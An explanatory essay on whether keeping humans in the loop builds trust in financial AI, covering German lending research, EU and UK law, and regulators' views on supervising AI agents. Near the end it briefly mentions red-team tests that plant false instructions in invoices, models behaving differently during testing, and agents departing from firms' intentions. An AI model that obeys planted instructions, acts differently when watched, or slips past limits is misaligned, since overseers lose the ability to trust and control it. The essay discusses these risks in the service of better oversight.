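# Does Keeping a Human in the Loop Build Trust in AI Across Financial Markets?

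## What a human in the loop does, and what counts as trust

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, each output of an automated system before it takes effect. In finance, the output might be a recommendation to buy a fund, a decision on a loan or an order to sell shares, and the person might be a banker, a credit analyst or a trader. Banks, lawmakers and many customers believe people will trust artificial intelligence (AI) with money only if a human oversees it. Others think the overseer mostly reassures people and does little to protect them.

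People often mix up three questions in this argument: whether a human's presence makes people trust AI more or follow its advice more often, whether the AI and its overseer deserve that trust, and whether people can review decisions at all at the speed and volume of modern markets. The answers can differ. For example, a customer may well feel reassured that a banker is involved even if the banker never opened the file.

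### One loan, four arrangements

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 specialists about how a consumer loan moves through a German bank. Ten worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. One bank adviser described a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance offer shortly before retiring. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay easily covered the gap. But under the bank's rules he had no income, and the rating system had no category for someone like him. The outcome of a loan application from this couple depends on where in the process the bank involves its staff.

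Under full automation, nobody at the bank sees the application. The couple fill in an online form, and software combines the bank's records (income, spending, account history) with a credit bureau score, which reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of current loans. Fixed rules turn the result into an approval or a refusal. The managers who chose the rules and the IT staff who programmed them shaped the outcome before the couple applied. One banker told Züger and colleagues that online forms have no free-text field for unusual circumstances. The husband has nowhere to mention the severance, and the couple get a refusal.

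With a human in the loop, a banker sees the file and the software's recommendation before the customer hears anything, and has the final say. In the German banks, the recommendation is a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. How much a person can change therefore depends on the colour of the light and on the person's job. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a plainer account of the same research from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot decide clear cases, apart from exceptional ones that they handle individually. Züger and colleagues describe somewhat wider authority to override the software.

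Either way, the couple now have a route to a loan, because a clerk who hears about the severance can take the application off the automated path, as one bank did for parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The same discretion can hurt an applicant. An adviser told the researchers that a business customer's figures looked fine to him, but the credit department turned the customer down because the bank had once had a default in that industry. A clerk who passes on every red light without looking into it adds very little compared with full automation. The European Court of Justice has ruled, in a case about Schufa, that a decision drawing strongly on an automated score can count as automated even when a person signs it.

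A human on the loop monitors an AI that acts by itself, and can step in or stop it. In lending, such a supervisor would typically watch the share of applications refused, the default rate and alerts about unusual patterns. She could pause the system, move the threshold for approval or pull out a batch of cases for checking. She would notice the couple's refusal only if the system refused enough early retirees for a pattern to show, and by then her correction would mostly help later applicants. Internal auditors and BaFin also examine lending products from time to time, but only after that.

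In review on appeal, the refusal goes out first, and a person looks at the case only if the couple object. This reviewer can overturn the refusal, and she may know more than the banker did, because their objection includes the severance letter and the pension date. Objecting is easier if the couple know that the decision depended on income, but HIIG reports that consumers often have little idea why a lender decided as it did.

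In practice, lenders combine these arrangements. A bank could approve green-light applications automatically, send yellow ones to an analyst and hear appeals on red ones. Some of the bankers who used the German systems every day called them AI, but the systems ran on if-then rules, not machine learning. Evidence from such banks is therefore about automated decisions in general.

The phrase "human in the loop" has no settled meaning. Computer scientists mostly use it for people who help to train a model. The European Commission has used it for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, and doubted that this was possible or desirable. Züger and colleagues want to count anyone whose work significantly affects the quality of decisions, at any stage. Their definition includes the managers who wrote the lending rules, so even a fully automated loan has humans in the loop. They also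 build on a list of nine roles by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors, which includes correcting errors, slowing a process down and carrying accountability. They add handling special cases, which the retiring couple needed.

### Who has to trust, and where

Customers don't see most of the AI used in finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms. Among the firms, 79% were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes, 75% to write software, 74% for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk. About two in five used AI for trading and portfolio analysis, and a little over a third for professional financial advice. Most of these uses, except software and fraud detection, were still pilots or in development. Of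 the firms, 52% were also trying or using AI agents, which plan and carry out steps such as payments with little human input. This makes it harder to review each step.

The people who depend on these systems are in very different positions. A retail investor can ignore an app's advice, but a borrower cannot ignore a loan refusal. Bank staff must decide whether to pass on recommendations that they may later have to answer for. Institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, place orders through trading software in markets where many other firms use such software too. Financial regulators must judge, largely from documents and audits, whether a bank has its models under control.

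People may not all be trusting the same thing. In *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance*, Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral (2026) point out that people can trust a model, its interface, the bank that runs it, the outside company that supplied it, or the whole arrangement. Someone who follows an app's advice without hesitation may simply be trusting the bank's name.

### Trust, reliance and related ideas

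Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or a firm when they could lose by it. Mirabile and colleagues define it slightly differently, as a belief that the other party will act competently, with integrity and in keeping with its role. Reliance is the act of following the AI's advice in a final decision. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves trust, judged by its accuracy, fairness and safeguards.

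Perceived fairness and market confidence also matter where there is no advice to follow. Perceived fairness is how fair the people affected by a decision judge the process or outcome to be. It suits credit, where borrowers have no choice about complying with the decision. Market confidence is participants' willingness to trade, lend and leave their money in a market. Researchers look for signs of it in trading volume, flows of money into and out of funds, and spreads, which are the gaps between the prices at which dealers buy and sell.

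*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people relied on two equally trustworthy advisers to different degrees. Participants decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans, then received advice and decided again. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, the other that it came from a banker working with an AI. The advice was identical, and both groups were told that it was right about 70% of the time. Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time in the banker group and 65% in the AI-only group, a gap that became statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

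Before they learned who their adviser was, participants guessed that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and a banker working alone less often. A bank that saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that they rated bankers' judgement highly. Their guesses about a banker and an AI working together did not explain the gap either.

That experiment did not examine perceived fairness or market confidence, which can also vary independently. A borrower may think a refusal perfectly fair, and a fund may keep its money in a market it distrusts because selling would cost too much.

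Trust has at least two components. Cognitive trust is the belief that an adviser is competent, and emotional trust is feeling at ease when depending on one. Yang and colleagues asked three questions about each. The answers on emotional trust were reasonably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.78 (1 means perfect consistency), but the figure for cognitive trust was only 0.41. The researchers dropped one question from each set, partly because of ambiguous German wording. Their study suggests that people followed the banker because of emotional trust. That may be right, but the study measured cognitive trust, the rival explanation, poorly.

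Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. It can lead a customer to ignore good advice, or a banker to override it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. This is a particular problem for a human in the loop, whose job is to check that output.

### How research on finance measures trust

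Mirabile and colleagues set out to map what researchers mean when they write about trust, AI and finance. In June 2025 they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 430 records. They kept 114, published between 2018 and 2025, and sorted them into six groups based on shared references. Then they read the five most central papers in each group in full.

Those thirty papers do not share a concept of trust. In work on AI governance, firms produce trust through transparency and accountability. In work on explainable AI, trust comes from being able to show a regulator or customer how a model reached its result. One study of human-like AI agents treats trust as something an agent can regain by apologizing after a mistake. Chatbot researchers look for trust in impressions of warmth and competence. Researchers on robo-advisers (automated investment services) look for it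 in whatever connects a product's design to people's willingness to use it. The last group of papers is about blockchains, which are shared records that are hard to tamper with. One of these papers uses the term "trustless trust" for a system in which verification by the network replaces faith in any particular party.

The methods are just as mixed. By the review's own listing, thirteen of the thirty studies are reviews of other literature, eight are surveys, five are experiments, and the rest are interview and technical studies. The surveys typically present people with several statements on one occasion and use a statistical model to infer an attitude from their answers. The list contains no field experiments, which Mirabile and colleagues want researchers to conduct.

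Some of these papers are only loosely about finance. The most central paper in the governance group is about predicting which employees will leave a company. Two of the five papers in the robo-adviser group study online shopping, and the blockchain papers are mostly about supply chains for food and wine. The search left out "reliance", "acceptance", "confidence" and "automation bias" as alternatives to "trust" to keep the concept narrow. It would therefore have missed a study that counted how often investors followed an algorithm but didn't mention trust in its title, abstract or keywords.

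The review is therefore good evidence of how loosely the field uses the word "trust", but much weaker evidence of what builds trust among bank customers. It presents its framework as descriptive and offers eight propositions for others to test. One is that more trust will improve decisions only if it matches what the system can do, a match the review calls calibration.

What a study appears to show about trust can depend on how it measures trust. Suppose a survey finds that customers want a human adviser, and an experiment finds that customers given an algorithm follow its advice. Both results may be correct, because the survey measured preference and the experiment measured reliance.

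Something similar happened in the online experiment by Yang and colleagues. The banker's involvement changed what people did with their money, but for participants with an average amount of doubt about their own decisions, neither cognitive nor emotional trust was significantly higher with the banker than without. The banker's effect on emotional trust grew as people became less sure of their decisions. A researcher could have reported that a human in the loop made a general difference to trust, or that it didn't, depending on whether she had only the investment decisions or only the questionnaires. The experiment had 87 participants, few enough that it could have missed a modest rise in the trust scores.

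## The view that human oversight builds trust

People who run AI in finance often mention human oversight and trust together. At a Microsoft event in London, the Bank of England's chief technology officer, Simon Bullers, called the bank's approach "trusted AI". Chambers, in *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, quotes him as explaining, "It's a copilot, not an autopilot, there's a human somewhere in the loop." The bank then had 2,000 AI agents for its roughly 5,800 employees and expected to have 5,000. "Somewhere" could mean a clerk who approves every output or a manager who reads a monthly report.

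The advisory firm Forrester tells financial companies that visible human oversight is essential if AI is to do more for their customers. Supporters make four arguments: a person can catch errors, take responsibility, hear what the data leave out, and give comfort. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different assumptions and matter to different people.

### Catching errors

Maik Taro Wehmeyer runs Taktile, which provides decision software to banks and insurers. In an interview for *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), he says the industry should worry most about an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right". In the insurance process he describes, an agent extracts information from a customer's documents and compares it with their policy. The insurer then applies its fixed rules. Routine claims go through automatically, and unusual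 ones go to a person.

That person can correct the case in front of her, and her corrections are also useful later. Wehmeyer suggests tracking the override rate, or how often people change the agent's work. If reviewers keep overturning the same kind of claim, the firm has found a weakness in the agent. He also wants reviewers to see what information the agent used and how it reached its conclusion, because otherwise they may approve whatever it produces.

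Human review makes the system more trustworthy only if reviewers see the bad decisions and correct more decisions than they spoil. Wehmeyer worries about errors that look right, but these may also look routine, and then nobody reviews them. His proposals to test an agent on old cases with known correct outcomes, and to keep checking its decisions after launch, deal with this problem better.

Risk managers and regulators are best placed to trust a system for this reason because they can compare overrides, defaults and complaints across thousands of cases. A customer sees one decision and usually can't tell whether anyone improved it. To trust the system for the same reason, she would have to believe that bankers are good at catching a machine's mistakes. That belief may be less common than banks assume, since participants in the online experiment by Yang and colleagues expected a banker working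 alone to be right less often than an AI.

### Taking responsibility

Forrester argues that consumers want AI's efficiency "only within a framework where humans remain accountable". This seems to be more than a legal point, because a bank remains responsible for a decision even when its staff take no part in it. Mills notes that the bank or insurer remains responsible for the final decision even when it uses another company's model.

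With a human in the loop, there is a specific person who can explain a decision and whose job and reputation are at stake. Wehmeyer considers it a clear warning sign when nobody can easily explain why a system made a decision. If a customer complains or a regulator asks questions months later, the firm will need a record and someone who understands it.

A person who signs off on an AI's decision must have the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise, her approval only gives the bank someone to blame. If she has all three, regulators and courts have good reason to value her role, as do large investors who can question her before they commit money. Ordinary customers benefit only if they can find out who decided and get an answer.

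Yang and colleagues mention a more personal version of this argument, listing shared responsibility among the things that people can offer and AI can't. An investor who loses money on a banker's recommendation can tell herself that the banker got it wrong too. The loss is just as large, but she might not have followed the advice if she had expected to be solely responsible for any loss. Sharing responsibility could have the opposite effect on the banker, who has a reason to trust a model less if she has to answer for it without understanding it.

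### Hearing what the data leave out

The best example supporting this argument is the retiring couple at the German bank, who needed to tell a clerk about the husband's severance pay.

This works only if applicants can explain their circumstances and the listener can act on what she hears. Even then, it mainly helps people whose files are misleading, such as the self-employed, recent immigrants or parents on leave. An applicant with a steady salary and a clean record gains little, and someone selling shares on an exchange gains nothing because the buyer has no interest in her circumstances.

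AI agents have also weakened the argument. Wehmeyer recommends them for information that needs interpretation, such as financial data scattered across several documents or an invoice in another language. An agent might well understand a severance letter. The bank could also add a free-text field to its online form without hiring anyone.

Supporters of human review think it takes judgement to decide whether a borrower's unusual circumstances justify an exception. They also think borrowers will accept a refusal more readily from someone who has listened to them. A borrower who cares most about equal treatment might disagree, since the outcome could depend on which clerk she gets.

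### Giving comfort

Forrester compares the human in the loop to a lifeguard at a swimming pool, who calms people's fears without having to speak to them. Yang and colleagues also discuss the emotional reassurance people can give at uncomfortable moments. They point to the investment firm Vanguard, whose Personal Advisor service combines AI-based advice with access to human experts. Its competitor Wealthfront offers a fully automated service.

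Human oversight can build trust only if customers know about it and are nervous enough to care. The argument is therefore most plausible for retail investors facing a risky or unfamiliar choice, and customers of a German savings bank did follow advice more often when a banker was involved. A pension fund with its own analysts needs less reassurance.

The comfort argument differs from the other three because it doesn't require the human to do anything to the output. A reviewer can catch errors without customers knowing about her, but she can comfort them only if they know she is there. The lifeguard comparison also assumes that the lifeguard can swim, since bathers would be safer without the comfort of one who can't.

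### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Lawmakers have mostly adopted the arguments about errors, responsibility and missing circumstances. The most important example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

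A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

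So Article 22 doesn't require a human in the loop for every loan decision. A bank that can use an exception may let software refuse the retiring couple, provided it offers them human review on appeal.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered what counts as an automated decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

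A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

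Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly and held that it can include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for its effect, the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

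The automated decision in this case was SCHUFA's score, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal couldn't take it outside Article 22. The judges worried about a gap in the law that would have left OQ without an explanation from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because a lender generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

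The ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the customer never invokes it. A credit bureau whose scores largely determine lending therefore needs to fall under one of the exceptions. German law has a provision on scoring, but the court that referred the case seriously doubted that it qualified as one.

The CJEU set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A bank whose analysts regularly depart from the score has a better argument that the score doesn't determine the outcome. Human review therefore has some legal importance, but only where it changes decisions.

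### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have reworded Article 22 to say when companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have changed the contract exception. At present, a customer can argue that automation wasn't necessary for her loan because a loan officer could have decided. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even if a human could have made the decision.

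The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this shifted Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, were more measured. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, published in February 2026, they asked for clarification so that the changes would be "meaningful and legally sound". The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, adds that both wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

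The Council, which represents the member states, moved some way towards them. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again begins with the person's right and keeps human intervention as a minimum safeguard. But its explanatory section retains a version of the Commission's point about contracts, that a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it.

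Such a rule would make it easier for a bank to justify refusing an application that nobody had looked at. The couple with the severance letter would still have the right to ask for a person. But a borrower who accepted a mistaken refusal without complaint would get no human check, so the change matters most for the argument about catching errors.

Article 22 has not changed yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February.

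### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 concerns the design of an AI system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision about one person. Companies that build a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

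Under Article 26, a bank that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses a weakness in the argument about responsibility, since a junior clerk with no power to overrule the software wouldn't meet the requirement.

Yet Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each loan. Oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a bank might comply with a human on the loop. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. There, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

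The list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. It also omits loans to companies, and trading algorithms and automated investment advice as such. The Act also defines AI more narrowly than some bankers do. Its preamble excludes systems that carry out rules written entirely by people. The if-then lending software in the German banks may therefore fall outside Article 14, even if the credit bureau's statistical model that feeds into it is covered.

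Lenders were due to come under these high-risk rules in August 2026, but the duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, in a separate omnibus law on AI. Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional agreement between Parliament and Council to 7 May 2026 and Parliament's vote to 16 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval later that month.

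### The UK and Hong Kong

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A clerk who passes on every automated rejection without opening the file would have trouble meeting the test.

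The same Act raised the standard for what counts as human involvement, but also made it easier for lenders to leave humans out of the first decision. Since February 2026, UK lenders have generally no longer needed a contract, consent or specific legal authorisation to automate a significant decision, although tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Lenders must tell customers about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

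In an August 2024 circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. A person should retain control of decision-making so that the model's output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should also let customers opt out and ask for human intervention where practicable, or at least let them request a review.

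This comes closest to the argument about errors, because a generative model can state falsehoods fluently and confidently. Tying the human in the loop to the early stage would allow banks to relax the checks once a system has proved reliable. Wehmeyer describes a similar progression, in which firms automate a few simple cases first and add others as the agent proves accurate.

### Whether the laws produce trust

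None of these rules depends on customers feeling more trusting. The CJEU said Article 22 is meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing, including errors and discrimination. The purpose of Article 14 of the AI Act is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A right can achieve its purpose and still lower trust. If OQ obtained a full explanation of her score and found a serious mistake in it, she would be better protected but would probably trust SCHUFA less.

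Lawmakers do make the broader claim that digital regulation builds trust. The preamble to the GDPR links strong data protection to the trust the digital economy needs to grow. In its May compromise text, the Council of the EU calls EU digital law a "mark of quality, safety and trustworthiness". Commenting on the planned reform, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, spoke of "maintaining trust", which assumes the law has created some.

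For Article 22's right to a human to build trust, borrowers would have to know about it, believe that lenders respect it, and become more willing to depend on automated lending as a result. Many may not know about the right, given how little borrowers tend to know about lenders' decisions. According to the EDPB, the data protection authorities assessed whether the proposed reform really simplifies the rules, whether it brings more legal certainty, and how it affects fundamental rights. They did not test whether the right builds trust.

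Article 14 can't have raised borrowers' trust through better oversight of credit scoring, because lenders don't yet have to comply with it. Article 22 has been in force long enough to have affected trust, but it began to apply across the whole EU on the same day, so no comparable group of EU borrowers was without it. Britain's departure from the old wording offers a rough comparison. Researchers could test whether borrowers' trust in automated lending has changed differently there since February 2026, if someone measured it beforehand.

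## The view that human oversight reassures without protecting

Even if a right to human review made borrowers more trusting, critics would want to know whether the review deserved that trust. Some believe reviewers mostly defer to the software and miss its mistakes. Others accept that a careful reviewer can catch mistakes, but think AI agents take too many steps, too quickly, for anyone to check each one. Giving a loan officer an hour for every file might well satisfy the first group, but it wouldn't help with an agent that makes thousands of payments an hour.

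### False reassurance

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, made an influential version of the first objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't, and that the policies also make faulty algorithms look legitimate.

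A welfare office, for example, might want to use an algorithm that many people distrust. It promises that an official will make every final decision, which weakens the objections. But the official can't reliably tell when the algorithm is wrong, so most of its errors remain. The public may now have an algorithm it would have rejected without the promise of supervision. If Green is right, a weak human check can be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix the algorithm or do without it.

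Reviewers can fail because they lack time, information or a reason to risk disagreeing. The University of Michigan notice *Green* (Hindi, 2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases. A clerk who receives a SCHUFA score doesn't know how the credit bureau calculated it, so she has little basis for disagreeing. Agreeing is probably also safer for her, because if she overrides the software and the borrower defaults, her manager will want to know why.

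Frequent disagreement with the software doesn't prove that a reviewer is helping, either. Suppose software assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. A clerk overrules it 20 times, correcting ten mistakes and reversing ten correct decisions. The bank still has 50 errors, but it can truthfully tell customers that its staff overrule the software when they see fit. Experiments on reviewers' errors can show whether real reviewers do better than this clerk.

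Green also argues that a human's presence wins trust whether or not it improves accuracy. The online experiment by Yang and colleagues gives this some support, since the banker's involvement increased reliance without improving accuracy. The added reliance didn't necessarily hurt anyone, because advice that is usually right may be worth following, but the same effect is dangerous when it leads people to follow advice they would do better to ignore.

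Green wrote about governments, and banks differ from them because a bank loses money when it lends to someone who can't repay, so it has a reason to pay for reviewers who catch that mistake. It has much less reason to catch a mistaken refusal, because it loses only some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. The bank also rarely finds out about the mistake, since it never sees whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. False reassurance is therefore a more serious worry for people whom a bank turns down than for the bank's shareholders.

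Companies that sell AI to banks and advisers can also benefit from the reassurance. In *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws* (2026), an opinion piece for financial advisers, Rachel Schwab warns about providers that use "human in the loop" as a "verbal safety net". An adviser who buys such a tool may assume that the provider's staff check its output, while the provider assumes that the adviser does.

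### Whether better review would answer Green

The obvious reply is that Green describes bad oversight, which firms could improve. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, took roughly this view in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft calls oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It says firms should reward staff for the quality of their reviews, so that careful work doesn't count against them. Firms should also investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, and those who overrule it so often that the agent must be faulty.

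A bank could adopt all of these suggestions, which address the reasons reviewers fail, and still not know whether its reviewers improve decisions. Green doubts that better human oversight is enough and proposes "institutional oversight". A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

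A bank could adopt the first stage fairly easily by taking old loans whose outcomes it knows, showing clerks the software's recommendations, and counting how many errors the clerks remove and how many they add. This would extend Wehmeyer's advice to test agents on old cases to the reviewers. The bank doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it would have to check those decisions another way, such as by having experienced analysts examine a sample without seeing the software's answer. The public vote would be harder to adopt because nobody expects a private bank to hold one before it changes its lending software, though a regulator could examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

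### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't protect customers may still protect her employer from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by design.

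One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water through part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from the level in a tank, which was a misleading guide. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

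Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But the designers had given them poor instruments, and the managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. The press mostly blamed the operators, who had the least influence over those decisions.

A loan officer who signs off on scores she can't inspect is in a similar position. If a journalist discovers that a bank has wrongly refused hundreds of applicants, the bank can point to the officer who approved each refusal. The bank remains legally responsible for the decisions, so it can't shift all the blame. But the officer may lose her job over a model she didn't choose or understand, while the managers who bought it keep theirs.

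Elish's argument weakens the claim that a named reviewer makes a system more accountable. Customers and regulators can question the reviewer, but she may not be the person responsible, and once they have blamed her, they may stop looking for the person who is. Human overseers can also fail by overriding a machine, not only by deferring to it. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly.

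### More actions than people can check

The objection about speed and volume applies even to excellent reviewers. If a bank's AI agent handled 10,000 customer requests a day, checking them at three minutes each would take 500 hours, which is a day's work for more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. An agent may take ten steps on one request, such as looking up an account, choosing a payment method and writing to a supplier. If someone had to approve every step at the same pace, the bank would need over 600 people, and it would probably be cheaper to have them do the work themselves.

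Firms raised this problem with regulators at three roundtables the Bank of England hosted in late 2025, for large global banks, for smaller and UK-focused banks, and for insurers. According to the Bank's summary, participants felt that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. They also doubted that risk managers could keep relying on an understanding of how a model turns inputs into outputs, since the newer models are too complex. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system produces.

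These participants were skeptical of human review of each output, but they weren't asking for less responsibility, and they broadly supported Britain's existing rules on managing model risk. They had a commercial interest in the answer, because cautious checks were slowing their plans for AI. The summary reports their opinions, which the Bank did not endorse.

The AI Consortium, a group of bankers, technologists and academics that advises British regulators, discussed the same problem in February 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets as well as back offices. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual parts in real time, not just its outputs. This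 would be more demanding than the outcome checks some firms favoured at the roundtables.

Some members also worried about a human on the loop, because agents may act too quickly for staff to raise the alarm before the damage spreads. The usual safeguards are circuit breakers, which pause activity when it crosses a set limit, and kill switches, which stop a system altogether. Members pointed out that a kill switch might also block payments people depend on. The Consortium questioned whether people could supervise agents in time, but it didn't propose leaving agents unsupervised. According to the minutes, members' views are not official policy.

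In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the FSB told the trade publication Risk.net that human checks on individual outputs are an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They wanted more human responsibility higher up in the firm, with someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before using AI. Their objection to output-by-output review as the main safeguard applies to slow systems as well as fast ones. For example, a person checking a chatbot's answers one by one may never notice that the bank has fed it an outdated price list.

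Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank and co-chair of the Consortium, made the argument at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that relying on a human in the loop "for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. That does not rule out human approval for some actions. A bank could let an agent pay routine bills by itself but require a person to approve the sale of a customer's shares. She also thought finance might need more sophisticated arrangements for accountability. Phoebe Seers of Reuters saw this as a potential shift at the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

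The FSB's draft keeps several kinds of oversight. Having a person approve every decision may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. For highly autonomous systems, including agents, the draft describes a "human in command", who decides how much freedom the system gets and sets its limits. Reuters reported in June that the FSB was worried that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene.

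Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance of 15 October calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. Firms can strengthen human review of dangerous actions while dropping it for routine ones, so the guidance need not be the reversal that the Risk.net headline alone might suggest.

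The agreement between the Bank and the FSB is slightly less impressive because Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the FSB. The FSB also cannot force firms to adopt the practices in its draft. When it published the draft, the FSB (2026) said it did not intend them to be an international standard.

### What would replace approval of every action

An agent that manages a customer's household money might pay her bills, move spare cash into savings and invest a little each month. If nobody approves each payment, the bank needs other ways to control the agent, and the FSB's June draft suggests many of them.

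The bank starts by testing the agent before customers can use it. Staff try to talk it into breaking its rules, perhaps by planting a false instruction in an invoice. They also test how it deals with other firms' agents, since two systems that behave sensibly alone may not do so together. Someone with the authority to delay the launch then decides whether the results are good enough. But Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently during testing. Members of the Consortium added that suppliers can change their models at short notice, and then the bank may be running a version it has never tested.

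The bank also limits what the agent may do. It could let the agent pay existing suppliers but not add new ones, and give it access only to the accounts it needs. The FSB suggests requiring approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests that firms could deny agents access to payment systems and have a person carry out the transaction. These measures put a human back in the loop for a small number of risky actions. If the bank requires approval only for payments above €1,000, an agent that has misunderstood its instructions could still make twenty payments of €900, so the bank would also need a daily limit.

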